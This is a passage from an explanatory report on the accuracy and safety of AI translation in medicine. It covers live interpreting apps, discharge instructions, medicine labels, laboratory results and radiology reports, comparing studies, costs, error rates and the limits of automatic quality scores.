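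Singh and colleagues estimate that LingualAI costs $0.03 to $0.04 to run for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by telephone or video. This is a saving of more than 99%, but the estimate includes only computing and fees for the software services the app uses, not tablets, support, staff training or quality checks. OpenAI's live translation model costs $0.034 a minute, or $0.34 for ten minutes, which is about ten times as much as LingualAI but still a small fraction of an interpreter's fee.

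The doctor's time may matter more than the price of the app or the interpreter. If that time costs $2 a minute, a $7 saving from using the app is lost when the visit takes three and a half minutes longer than it would with an interpreter. The app looks much better when the alternative is to wait half an hour for an interpreter or go without one.

### Three steps or one

Replacing LingualAI's chain with a single model that turns speech directly into speech might not fix its weak voice and slow delivery. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs. On recordings of people reading aloud, they translated about equally well, but direct models produced more natural speech, while chains better preserved the speaker's voice and timing.

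For medical speech, judges preferred the chain to the direct models. Koudounas and colleagues took 40 clips of 8 to 14 seconds from MultiMed-ST, the collection of medical videos described earlier, and translated them between English and Chinese. Three native speakers of the target language judged each clip, using a correct text and a glossary. They preferred a chain of Whisper, the language model Gemma 3 and CosyVoice3 70% of the time, and the direct model Qwen3-Omni 17% of the time. SeamlessM4T, a direct model built specially for translation, never came first.

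Koudounas and colleagues credit the separate translation model. In the medical clips, automatic scores for translation quality predicted listeners' judgements well, but scores for voice naturalness did not. No automatic score reliably predicted whether listeners would trust a translation in a real medical setting. Improving LingualAI's voice may therefore help less than its developers hope if translation errors remain. However, clinicians rated confidence 0.61 points lower for LingualAI than for interpreters despite nearly equal scores for meaning, so a bad enough voice probably does reduce trust.

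The weakest component limits the quality of the whole chain. The chain did well from French and Italian into English but very poorly from English into Hindi and Korean, which Koudounas and colleagues attribute to a shortage of speech for training synthesisers. The medical comparison covered only one pair of languages, and a translation can be preferred to another and still be unsafe. Qwen3-Omni, the direct model in that comparison, is also not the newest. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Realtime-Translate includes no results from medical conversations, so it is still unclear how the chain compares with the latest systems.

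### Interpreters as supervisors

Singh and colleagues do not want LingualAI to replace interpreters. They propose that it handle routine, low-risk exchanges, such as standard instructions, while a certified interpreter follows the translations live and can correct or override them. The interpreter would take over when

- the conversation involves a high-stakes clinical decision
- it becomes emotionally charged
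- the software has low confidence in its output
- it detects an ambiguous term
- the patient or clinician asks for a person.

The last trigger is the simplest and may be the most reliable. The software's confidence score is a weaker guide, because errors such as a missing "no" leave a normal sentence that the software may still rate highly. A routine exchange can also become serious without warning. A patient answering questions about nasal rinses may mention sudden loss of vision, and if the app mistranslates that remark, the remark may never trigger the call for help.

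The cost depends on how many conversations one interpreter supervises. With one interpreter per visit, the hospital pays for both the app and the interpreter. Having one interpreter supervise five visits at once saves money, but the interpreter will miss errors in one room while dealing with another. If an interpreter joins only when called, and one visit in five needs a full ten minutes of interpreting for $6.90, the average cost is about $1.42 a visit. That saves nearly 80%, provided that an interpreter is free to answer. A quick handover is harder when interpreters are scarce, which is also when the app is attractive.

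*Beyond translation* is stricter and would require a professional interpreter from the start for consent, complex diagnoses, mental health and end-of-life care. Staff would also stop and call one whenever they doubt that the patient has understood. This avoids relying on the software to detect its own limits, though staff still have to notice when a patient may not have understood. More evidence on live translation may come from Melbourne, where Monash Health began testing an AI tool in its hospitals and clinics in 2026, initially in ten languages. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, 45% of Monash Health's patients speak a language other than English at home. The tool's developer, Heidi, is a partner in the evaluation, so an outside check would be useful there too.

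### What surgical patients preferred

The LingualAI study included no patients. In a separate study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, researchers interviewed 23 Spanish-speaking adults at different stages of surgical care. The participants watched simulated postoperative conversations, some with an AI interpreter and some with a human interpreter on video. The AI product was No Barrier, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

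*Study examines perceptions of AI and RVI language interpretation tools* (Paone, 2026) reports that patients liked AI for straightforward or urgent exchanges because it was fast, private and literal, but preferred a video interpreter for emotional conversations and cultural nuance. The researchers did not ask them to name a single favourite. *Lost in Translation* (Mass General Brigham, 2026) adds that patients doubted whether AI could cope with dialect and emotion, but also complained of delays, interruptions and possible inaccuracy with video interpreters. Above all, they wanted to be able to choose between the two.

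Hospitals that treat a human interpreter as better in every respect can easily overlook patients' wish for privacy. A patient from a small community may know the interpreter, or fear that the interpreter knows a relative. The supervision that Singh and colleagues propose would take away some of the privacy the app offers, since an interpreter would be following the conversation even when the patient had chosen the app.

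The study's 23 patients are enough to identify reasons for a preference but too few to show how common each reason is. Watching a simulation is also easier than hearing one's own bad news through a tablet. Patients can judge speed and tone far better than accuracy, because they don't know what the doctor said in English.

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, had 174 people record requests in English, about half of them on health. Four systems translated the requests into written Portuguese. The speakers, who didn't know Portuguese, rated how usable each translation seemed, then rated it again after learning how well a Portuguese reader had answered questions about it. The average rating fell in every group, by 0.19 points out of 5 for white Americans, 0.20 for Black Americans and 0.40 for native Hindi speakers, whose final average of 3.35 was the lowest. Overall, the speakers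 found only about half of the translations usable. The reader's answers predicted the final ratings much better than standard automatic scores did. A hospital that lets patients choose between an app and an interpreter could ask a few patients what they understood from the app and tell others the results before they choose.

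## Machine-translated discharge instructions

Patients leaving hospital usually get a sheet of discharge instructions listing their diagnosis, medicines, follow-up visits and return precautions, which are the symptoms that should bring them back. They follow it at home, with no nurse or interpreter to notice a misunderstanding. Professional translation often takes several days, while software takes seconds. Because the doctor's text is already typed, any errors come from the translation and not from speech recognition.

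### Thirty-four sheets from Seattle

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) studied 34 discharge instruction sheets that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The sheets had a median length of 243 words, and most consisted of templated text. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated all of them into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali.

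Azure AI Translator is a neural network built only for translation. The hospital had also considered a large language model, but its language staff preferred the translator's output, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent text. The team tried adapting the translator with the hospital's existing translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). Only the Vietnamese version improved, so they used the standard model for the other languages, including Somali, for which Microsoft did not offer adaptation. Both decisions rested on trials of just two sheets per language.

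The researchers cut the sheets into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators scored each section from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without being told which version was which. The same translator scored both versions of a section. Adequacy means accuracy and completeness. A 5 for error severity means that any errors would not affect care. The table gives the machine's average score, then the professionals', with the 95% confidence interval for the machine's shortfall in brackets.

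| Language | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82, 4.20 (0.23 to 0.53) | 4.61, 4.70 (−0.02 to 0.19) | 4.46, 4.54 (−0.04 to 0.20) | 4.66, 4.69 (−0.09 to 0.14) |
| Vietnamese | 3.01, 3.70 (0.55 to 0.84) | 3.82, 4.36 (0.40 to 0.68) | 3.45, 4.03 (0.42 to 0.76) | 3.59, 4.42 (0.66 to 1.00) |
| Chinese | 3.02, 3.91 (0.72 to 1.06) | 4.23, 4.72 (0.34 to 0.64) | 3.31, 4.26 (0.77 to 1.14) | 3.45, 4.35 (0.69 to 1.12) |
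| Somali | 2.08, 3.79 (1.53 to 1.89) | 2.59, 4.45 (1.68 to 2.03) | 2.31, 4.28 (1.80 to 2.13) | 2.43, 4.47 (1.86 to 2.23) |

Machine translation counted as non-inferior only if the whole interval lay below the margin of 0.20 points. In Spanish, it was non-inferior on adequacy and error severity but clearly worse on fluency. The interval for meaning just reached 0.20. Martos and colleagues call this result "inferior" in their discussion, but the data are also compatible with no difference. In the other three languages, every interval lay entirely above the margin.

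The Spanish translations passed on adequacy, but their interval cleared the threshold by only 0.01. The analysis treated the 148 sections as independent, although they came from 34 sheets. If errors tend to cluster in particular sheets, the true intervals are wider than the published ones, and the Spanish translations might not pass with the wider interval.

The scorers gave the worst severity rating, "harms patient", to an error in an asthma plan. The English told families what to do in the "yellow zone", when a child is starting to feel unwell: take the rescue medicine and the usual controller medicines. The translation kept the heading and "I do not feel good" but left out the instruction. Another sheet told parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, before each feed. The translation called it a "test tube". If a parent doesn't check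 and the tube has slipped into the airway, the feed can go into the child's lungs. A warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which the scorers rated less harmful. (The paper does not identify the language of these examples, or whether the machine or a professional made the errors.)

### From a sentence to a whole sheet

A patient takes home a whole sheet, so a low error rate per sentence can be misleading. If a translator gets each sentence right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* sentences is

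P(at least one error) = 1 − pⁿ

At 98% accuracy per sentence, a 20-sentence sheet has a 33% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). At 90% accuracy, the chance is 88%.

*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate, especially in Chinese and Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6% or less, apparently counted over whole sets of instructions, so most of the inaccuracies must have been minor.

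Martos and colleagues counted errors by section and by sheet. They called an error clinically impactful if the scorer thought it would at least delay care.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Sheets, machine | Sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

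In Spanish, the machine and professional translations each had impactful errors in ten sections. The machine's ten affected sections were spread over eight sheets, about as many as would be expected if errors fell at random, while the professionals' were in only four. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22). If it is real, machine translation would put twice as many families at risk as professional translation, despite the same error rate per section.

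More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets and about a third of the Somali ones had at least one impactful error. Strict scoring may partly explain these rates, since different people scored each language. But a hospital that pays for professional translation shouldn't assume its sheets are free of errors.

### Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese

The Seattle results apply to one program, but clinicians often use whatever is free online. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency physicians in Massachusetts adapted four short discharge sheets from real ones, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. One professional translator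 per language rated the translations.

| Language | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3.94 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Vietnamese | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.69 |

These are average ratings out of 5. Only ChatGPT-4's lead over Google Translate in Albanian was statistically significant. The translators found potentially harmful errors in two Albanian sheets and one Portuguese sheet from both Copilot and Google Translate, and none from ChatGPT-4. The paper gives a total of five such errors, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. But ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, and a tool that made a harmful error in one sheet out of five would still produce 12 sheets without one about 7% of the time.

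In the Albanian sheet on bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into "appointments". Doctors use "dates" to mean how far along a pregnancy is, so the patient could wrongly think she had an appointment. ChatGPT-4 left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate" in the same sheet. The translator who assessed the error did not class it as harmful, but a normal fetal heart rate is 110 to 160 beats a minute, and a woman who mistook such a figure for her own heart rate might be alarmed.

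All three tools had trouble with abbreviations. They left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English or translated it into a form that patients would not recognise, leaving them unsure which doctor to call. Google Translate replaced one English acronym with the correct Portuguese one, but Brazilian patients wouldn't have understood that either. Doctors could prevent most of these errors by writing the words out.

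The Vietnamese results are hard to reconcile with those from Seattle. The translator in Massachusetts found nothing potentially harmful in 12 Vietnamese translations, whereas the Seattle scorers found impactful errors in 41% of sections. Wu and colleagues used shorter texts, different software and a single judge. They also had no professional translations for comparison, so it isn't clear whether that judge would have scored a good human translation at 3.7 or 5.

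### Tests of later models

Several studies have tested language models released after ChatGPT-4. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to translate 100 randomly chosen sheets from a Boston emergency department into Spanish. Two physicians and two medical interpreters rated the translations, and the average for each quality was between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer gave one sheet a 3 because it translated "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, which the team then accepted as one of several correct Spanish terms.

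The reviewers found no unacceptable translations among 100, which is a good result, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The reviewers may also have been lenient. They gave the model 4.8 for fluency, while the Seattle scorers gave professional Spanish translators only 4.20. Carreras Tartak and colleagues did not include human translations for comparison, which would have shown how lenient their reviewers were.

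Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested the newest models in this group: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, all from 2025. After translation and back-translation, scores for similarity of meaning were 0.955 for Haitian Creole, 0.950 for Tagalog and 0.954 for Spanish. Such close scores would be a large improvement, because an earlier study they cite, which tested ChatGPT and Google Translate, found many more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish.

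However, the documents were public leaflets about vaccines and cancer, which are better written than most discharge sheets. The models may also have seen the leaflets and their professional translations during training. To check for memorisation, Anyaegbuna and colleagues shuffled the sentences and repeated the test. Most scores barely changed, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%. Tagalog and Haitian Creole did worse than the high-resource languages (0.837 against 0.879) on COMET, another automatic score, which compares a translation with a professional one. No clinician or patient read any of the translations, so the evidence for the newest models depends on how well automatic scores detect dangerous errors.

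### How automatic scores miss a "no"

BLEU, the score that *MultiMed-ST* used to compare translations with a reference, has this formula:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for sequences of two, three and four words. B lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

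Suppose the reference translation is *Tome este medicamento con comida todas las mañanas* ("Take this medicine with food every morning"). A program adds one word and writes *No tome este medicamento con comida todas las mañanas*, which tells the patient not to. Eight of its nine words match the reference, as do seven of eight word pairs, six of seven three-word sequences and five of six four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 5/9, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 86. Another program correctly writes *Tómese esta medicina cada mañana con alimentos*, which shares only the word *con* with the reference and scores 0. In practice, researchers calculate BLEU over long texts, where a single added "no" would hardly change the score.

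Researchers at the University of Colorado found errors of this kind in Spanish discharge instructions translated by language models (Lammert, 2026, *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*). They compared clinicians' reviews with BLEU, two similar scores (NIST and ROUGE) and a newer score based on embeddings. The automatic scores often suggested good quality even when clinicians found wrong medication instructions, missing return precautions, or mistakes in negation and urgency. One of the researchers, Yanjun Gao, gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food".

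An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning, and two texts count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. Comparing embeddings solves BLEU's problem with synonyms. But texts about the same subject get similar lists, so the Colorado researchers warn that general-purpose embeddings may barely separate "daily" from "twice daily", or "mild discomfort" from "severe pain". Anyaegbuna and colleagues used a similarity score of this type, and they acknowledge that it may miss an invented dose or a reversed instruction. Their near-equal scores for Haitian Creole and Spanish are therefore evidence that the models convey the general content of a leaflet, but only weak evidence that the doses are right.

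Automatic scores can fail on less familiar text too, which could lead a hospital that relies on them to choose a bad translation over a good one. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert marks for translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. On one automatic score, two Claude translations of different passages received 19.4% and 13.8%, but experts had marked the first 21.8 out of 100 and the second 97.9.

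A doctor deciding whether to hand over a newly written sheet has no reference translation to compare it with, so needs another way to check it. Mehandru and colleagues gave physicians machine-translated emergency instructions along with either an automatic quality estimate or a back-translation. The estimates improved the physicians' judgement of when to rely on a translation, but back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors. A doctor who reads "do not take with food" in a back-translation knows which instruction to check, which a quality score alone would not show.

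### Correcting ChatGPT's drafts

The most thorough check is for a translator to read and correct the machine's draft. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, compared this method with ChatGPT-4o alone (November 2024 version) and with professional translation from scratch. They used 20 texts, averaging 75 words, that doctors at a children's hospital had written for individual patients. Different linguists from the same company corrected the drafts and produced the professional translations. 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations in six languages without knowing which method had produced each one.

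Uncorrected ChatGPT-4o drafts matched the professional translations in Spanish and Bengali, were somewhat worse in Arabic and Chinese, and did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, they averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations and 3.9 for the corrected drafts. The corrected drafts beat the professional translations on overall quality in Armenian, Spanish and Bengali and matched them in Arabic, Chinese and Somali. Across all six languages, raters preferred the corrected draft 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4% of the time.

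The Bengali result is surprising because Bengali is usually considered a language with little digital text. It suggests that a hospital can't predict how well a model will translate a language just by knowing how much digital text exists in it.

| Language | Minutes to correct a draft | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
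| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Average | 7.1 | 16.8 |

Correcting the machine drafts took, on average, less than half as long as translating from scratch. It saved hardly any time in Armenian, as expected when the drafts are poor. The Somali drafts were also poor, but the linguist spent under four minutes on each, about a third of the time spent on each Armenian draft. The corrected Somali texts scored below the professional translations on fluency and on adequacy, a rating of how much of the information was preserved.

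One explanation is that the Somali linguist accepted too much of the draft. A fluent reviewer can skim a text that looks finished and miss what it omits, and Brewster and colleagues warn against relying too much on automated output. But linguists also work at different speeds. Only linguists, two per language, rated adequacy, and Brewster and colleagues report ratings but not how many errors the reviewers missed, so their study can't show how reliable the correction was. Planting known errors in the drafts, as Rabotin and colleagues did with interpreters' speech, would show how many the reviewers miss.

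The times also exclude administration and waiting in the translation company's queue. Martos and colleagues put the turnaround for professional translation at 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases and more commonly several days. Saving a linguist ten minutes will not get the sheet to a patient who is leaving in half an hour, unless the hospital has someone ready to correct it. American rules, covered in a later section, require human review of machine translations of critical text.

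### Compared with no translation

Most of these studies compare software with professional translators. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong, who worked on the study by Kong and colleagues, argues that the risk of a wrong translation should instead be weighed against the risk of giving patients instructions only in English. She still recommends professional translators where possible, and would consider unaided machine translation only for low-risk communication from English to Spanish.

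Her argument relies partly on a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English got discharge instructions in that language. The figure comes from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which examined 100 such patients' records from 2017 to 2022 at one Boston hospital. The study sampled 20 records from each of five language groups, so 8% is not the hospital's overall rate. Four Spanish speakers, two Haitian Creole speakers, one Cape Verdean Creole speaker and one Vietnamese speaker had instructions in their own language. None of the 20 patients who spoke other languages did.

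*Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, found that 55% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language. Return precautions appeared in 61% of the instructions given to patients who preferred another language, compared with 91% for English speakers, and translation can't add these warnings if the doctor leaves them out.

Khoong's argument is strong for Spanish. The Seattle program came close to professional quality in everything except fluency, and the language models did at least as well according to the raters who assessed them. A patient who can't read English will usually be safer with such a translation than without one.

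The argument may fail for Somali, because 33 of Seattle's 34 machine-translated sheets had an impactful error. A patient who can't read an English sheet may ask a relative or phone the hospital, but has every reason to trust a Somali sheet from the hospital. Jue (2026) describes a small test at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, in which staff translators received machine translations without the English originals. ChatGPT and Google Translate had both produced nonsense and made-up words in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya. Nonsense may at least prompt a patient to ask for help, unlike an asthma plan with the medicines missing. The software has so far been least reliable in less common languages, whose speakers need it most, since they were the ones who most often went without a translation in the Boston records.

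*Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026) made the comparison that Khoong asks for, with 65 Spanish-speaking adult patients at an emergency department. The first 22 received the usual instructions, and the next 43 also received a Spanish translation by Claude Sonnet 3.5. A Spanish-speaking physician checked every translation within 24 hours and found one clinically significant error, in which "driving" became *conducción*, which can also mean the conduction of electricity or heat. With only 43 translations, the true rate of such errors could be well under 1% or above 10%. Patients could also act on an error before the physician found it.

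Researchers then interviewed the patients they could reach, 13 from the first group and 30 from the second. Both groups understood their diagnosis, tests, treatment, prescriptions, medical advice and follow-up well, and the translation made no clear difference. The median score for return precautions, the warnings about when to come back, rose from 1 to 2 on a four-point scale. This is a useful gain, but a 2 still means poor understanding. The study did not assign patients to the groups at random, and the patients who answered may have differed from those who did not.

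A translation therefore doesn't ensure that patients understand their instructions. The English texts in Brewster's study required the reading level of a 15- to 18-year-old, and a faithful translation will be about as hard to read. Slator's *Research Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a separate paper in which Anyaegbuna and others propose testing whether patients can identify the safe course of action after reading the sheet. They would require understanding to be no worse than with a certified human translation. A machine translation could fail that test and still be much better than English alone, so a trial would need to compare patients given machine translation, certified human translation and English alone.

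In the meantime, Jue recommends that hospitals without a professional translation go through the English sheet with the patient and a qualified interpreter, by phone or video, before the patient leaves. The patient can ask questions, and the doctor can ask the patient which symptoms would make them come back. But the patient still goes home with a sheet they can't read, and by the third day they may not remember whether the interpreter said to take the tablets with food.

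## Medicine labels, test results and reports in two languages

A medicine label is much shorter than a discharge sheet, and patients may read it every time they take a dose. Sharif and Tse (2010), in *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, tested the translation software used by pharmacies in the Bronx, New York. Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation* gives the details of the study, which appeared in *Pediatrics*. About three quarters of the 286 pharmacies surveyed offered labels in Spanish. Nearly 90% of those used a computer to translate, 11% used staff and 3% used professional interpreters. The researchers then generated 76 labels themselves, using 13 of the 14 programs pharmacists had named, and half of the labels contained at least one error. The error rate may have been different for the labels that patients took home.

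In the best-known error, the software failed to translate the English word "once", which means eleven in Spanish. Pharmacy Times (2007) described a label for a skin medicine that read "Aplicarse once cada dia til rash is clear". Because the label starts in Spanish, with the word for "apply", a Spanish speaker has no reason to read the second word as English. A mother followed the directions and the inflammation got worse, though without permanent harm. The same error on a tablet label could lead a patient to take eleven times the intended dose. The correct Spanish for "once a day" is *una vez al día*. Fierce Healthcare's *Up to half of Spanish-translated prescriptions include dangerous mistakes* mentions another error from the Bronx study, in which *boca* ("mouth") became *poca* ("little").

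Current translation software processes whole sentences and is much less likely to leave an English word in a Spanish sentence. But pharmacies still print wrong doses. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (2024), in an article also called *Lost in Translation*, describes a prescription for liraglutide, a diabetes drug that patients inject once a day. The pharmacy's computer produced *Inyectar 3 veces al dia*, "inject 3 times a day". The pharmacy dispensed the drug with this label several times before anyone noticed, and the institute did not know whether the patient came to harm. The label was entirely in Spanish, so the patient had less reason to question it than patients had with the Bronx labels, which often looked wrong because they mixed two languages.

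### Label laws since the Bronx study

Between 2008 and 2012, New York City and New York State introduced rules that require chain pharmacies to translate labels into the most common local languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Access Regulations* (Weiss, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 48 of the city's chain pharmacies in 2006 and 77 in 2015. Among those that saw patients with limited English every day, the share that printed translated labels daily rose from 15% to 67%. By 2015, every chain pharmacy surveyed said it could print them.

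These answers came from pharmacists, who had more reason to give a favourable account once the law required translation. Only half of the pharmacies contacted in 2015 took part. Weiss and colleagues did not check the labels, so their study can't show whether translations became more accurate. The rules don't cover small independent pharmacies, although 49% of these regularly provided translated instructions in 2006, compared with 11% of chains.

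Other states differ on whether the English directions must stay on the label. In California, the Business and Professions Code's *Section 4076.6* (2020) requires them beside the translation "whenever possible", and otherwise on a separate document. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Language requirements for prescription drug labels* requires both languages on the label and covers at least 14 languages besides English. The list in Oregon Health Authority's *Pharmacy LEP Requirements* includes Somali, the language in which Seattle's translation program did worst on discharge sheets. An Oregon pharmacy therefore can't rely on a program just because it works well in Spanish.

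From 22 January 2027, Washington State will allow pharmacies to leave out the English directions when they provide translated ones (Washington State Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission, 2025, *WSR 25-04-003*). Pharmacies will have to attach translated directions to the container if the patient asks, and offer them if the patient obviously has limited English. The drug's name and the rest of the label will stay in English. If the directions are only in Amharic, a paramedic who doesn't read Amharic can see which drug the patient takes but not how much or how often.

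The adopted rule sets no limit on the number of languages. The Commission proposed changes in May 2026 and held a hearing on 23 July, according to its *August 2026 Washington State Newsletter*. In *Accessible Prescription Drug Labeling CR-102 June 2026 Rule*, the Washington State Hospital Association (2026) supports a proposed change that would limit the duty to the ten most used languages other than English, arguing that translation companies offer only a limited number. This constraint is real, but the limit would exclude the patients least likely to find a translation elsewhere.

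### One laboratory line

A laboratory result puts a lot of meaning into a few characters, with no surrounding sentence to reveal a mistake. Suppose a patient brings an American doctor this line from a Spanish hospital:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | 03/04/2026 PCR 12,5 mg/dL (VR < 0,5) |
| Faulty translation | 03/04/2026 PCR 12.5 mg/L (VR < 0.5) |
| Correct translation | 3 April 2026: C-reactive protein 12.5 mg/dL (reference range: below 0.5 mg/dL) |

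In Spanish, PCR can stand for *proteína C reactiva*, a protein that rises with inflammation, but in English it usually means a laboratory method for detecting genetic material, such as that of a virus. The software copied the date exactly, but an American will read 3/4, meant as 3 April, as 4 March and think the result is a month older than it is.

The most dangerous change is the missing "d". A level of 12.5 mg/dL is 25 times the upper limit and may mean a serious infection, while 12.5 mg/L is a tenth of that and only slightly raised. The doctor might notice the error from the reference range, but its label, *VR* (*valores de referencia*), is still in Spanish and the range has no unit of its own.

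The faulty version handles the decimal comma correctly. Leaving "12,5" unchanged would probably have done no harm, because no American would write a number that way. Leaving "1,250" unchanged is riskier, because an American would read it as 1250 instead of 1.25.

Even correct numbers can confuse patients when several appear together. *Language Barrier* (Flores, 2006) describes Spanish-speaking parents who were given an English prescription for iron drops for their ten-month-old daughter. The prescription listed the strength (15 mg per 0.6 ml), the amount to give (1.2 ml daily) and the dose by weight (3.5 mg/kg). A parent who read the 15 as millilitres would give 12.5 times the intended dose.

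A negation can be lost in writing as easily as in speech, turning "no evidence of cancer" into "evidence of cancer." The word "positive" can mislead even when it is translated correctly. In everyday language it suggests good news, but a positive HIV test means the test found signs of infection. Spanish *positivo* has the same two senses, so a literal translation keeps the ambiguity. "The test found signs of HIV infection" is clearer, but the laboratory or doctor should write that explanation, because a translator who rewrites a result is also interpreting it.

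### Breast imaging reports in Arabic

In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave five English reports to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini in February 2026 to test whether language models could translate such reports for patients. BI-RADS is a standard scale for breast imaging, and its numbers are easy to misread. Category 0 means the patient needs more imaging, not that the risk is zero, and category 6 means a biopsy has already proved cancer.

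The models received detailed instructions to keep every number, unit, date, BI-RADS category and recommendation, and to leave ambiguous abbreviations unchanged instead of guessing their meaning. They were allowed to add a standard explanation of the category. Fifty radiologists, nearly all native Arabic speakers, then rated the translations without knowing which model had produced them.

| Model | Average rating out of 5 | Radiologists whose average rating was 4 or higher |
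|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.73 | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 3.54 | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 3.03 | 6% |

The same instructions evidently didn't produce equally good translations. The radiologists rated the translations on eight qualities, including clarity, accurate terminology and safe wording, but all eight scores rose and fell together almost perfectly. The radiologists were probably recording a single overall impression, so a separate average for safety adds little information.

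Alarifi and colleagues checked left and right against the originals and found no errors in the 15 translations. With so few translations, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%. They report no similar check of measurements. The instructions also required the models to replace clock positions with descriptions of the location. This extra step depends on the side, because two o'clock is in the upper outer part of the left breast but the upper inner part of the right.

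The models were translating and simplifying at the same time, and simplifying introduces errors of its own. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a January 2026 review of summaries that did not involve translation, found invented content or distorted qualifiers, which could turn "possible" into "probable", in about 2% to 7% of them. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a Spanish test of small models on 50 medical reports, in which all four model families sometimes dropped important details, changed or invented data, or wrote incoherent text. A hospital that translates first and simplifies afterwards can at least find out which step introduced an error.

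The Arabic study can't show which languages do worst. Alarifi and colleagues cite a wider review, which found that performance varied by language and that Arabic needed more testing. Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared eight languages, but they used public leaflets, which lack the abbreviations and fragments found in a patient's results.

### Doctors reading foreign records

A doctor who receives records from abroad has the opposite problem. The most detailed evidence comes from *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), a Heidelberg study that used the translation service DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English. Eight radiologists compared the translations with the originals, scored them from 1 to 5 and corrected the errors. All eight read the same 30 reports, and one radiologist read each of the other 280.

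Of the radiologists' ratings, 65% were good or excellent and 11% were poor or unusable. In one report, *Mehrsklerosierung*, which here means increased hardening or density of tissue, became "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the brain and spinal cord. In another, changes in the brain's white matter became "medullary changes", which could suggest a different part of the nervous system. A third translation placed a finding in the joint at the base of a toe instead of a joint within a finger or toe. German and English are closely related and both have plenty of training text, so these errors are not limited to low-resource languages.

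Seibold and colleagues also compared several translation systems on the 30 shared reports. Errors in abbreviations, terminology, anatomy and diagnosis recurred, while errors in negation, side of the body and follow-up advice were rarer. GPT-5.1's translations were closest to the radiologists' corrected versions, with a BLEU score of 61.5. This comparison doesn't rank the systems fairly, because the corrected versions kept much of DeepL's wording.

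The eight radiologists hardly agreed on the scores (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.078, where 0 is chance). Their corrected texts were much more alike, with an average BLEU score of 83 between pairs. Seibold and colleagues conclude that experts agree better on what to change than on how bad a translation is. They may be right, but the BLEU score overstates the agreement because all eight started from the same draft and left most of it alone. Their versions would overlap heavily even if they had corrected different words.

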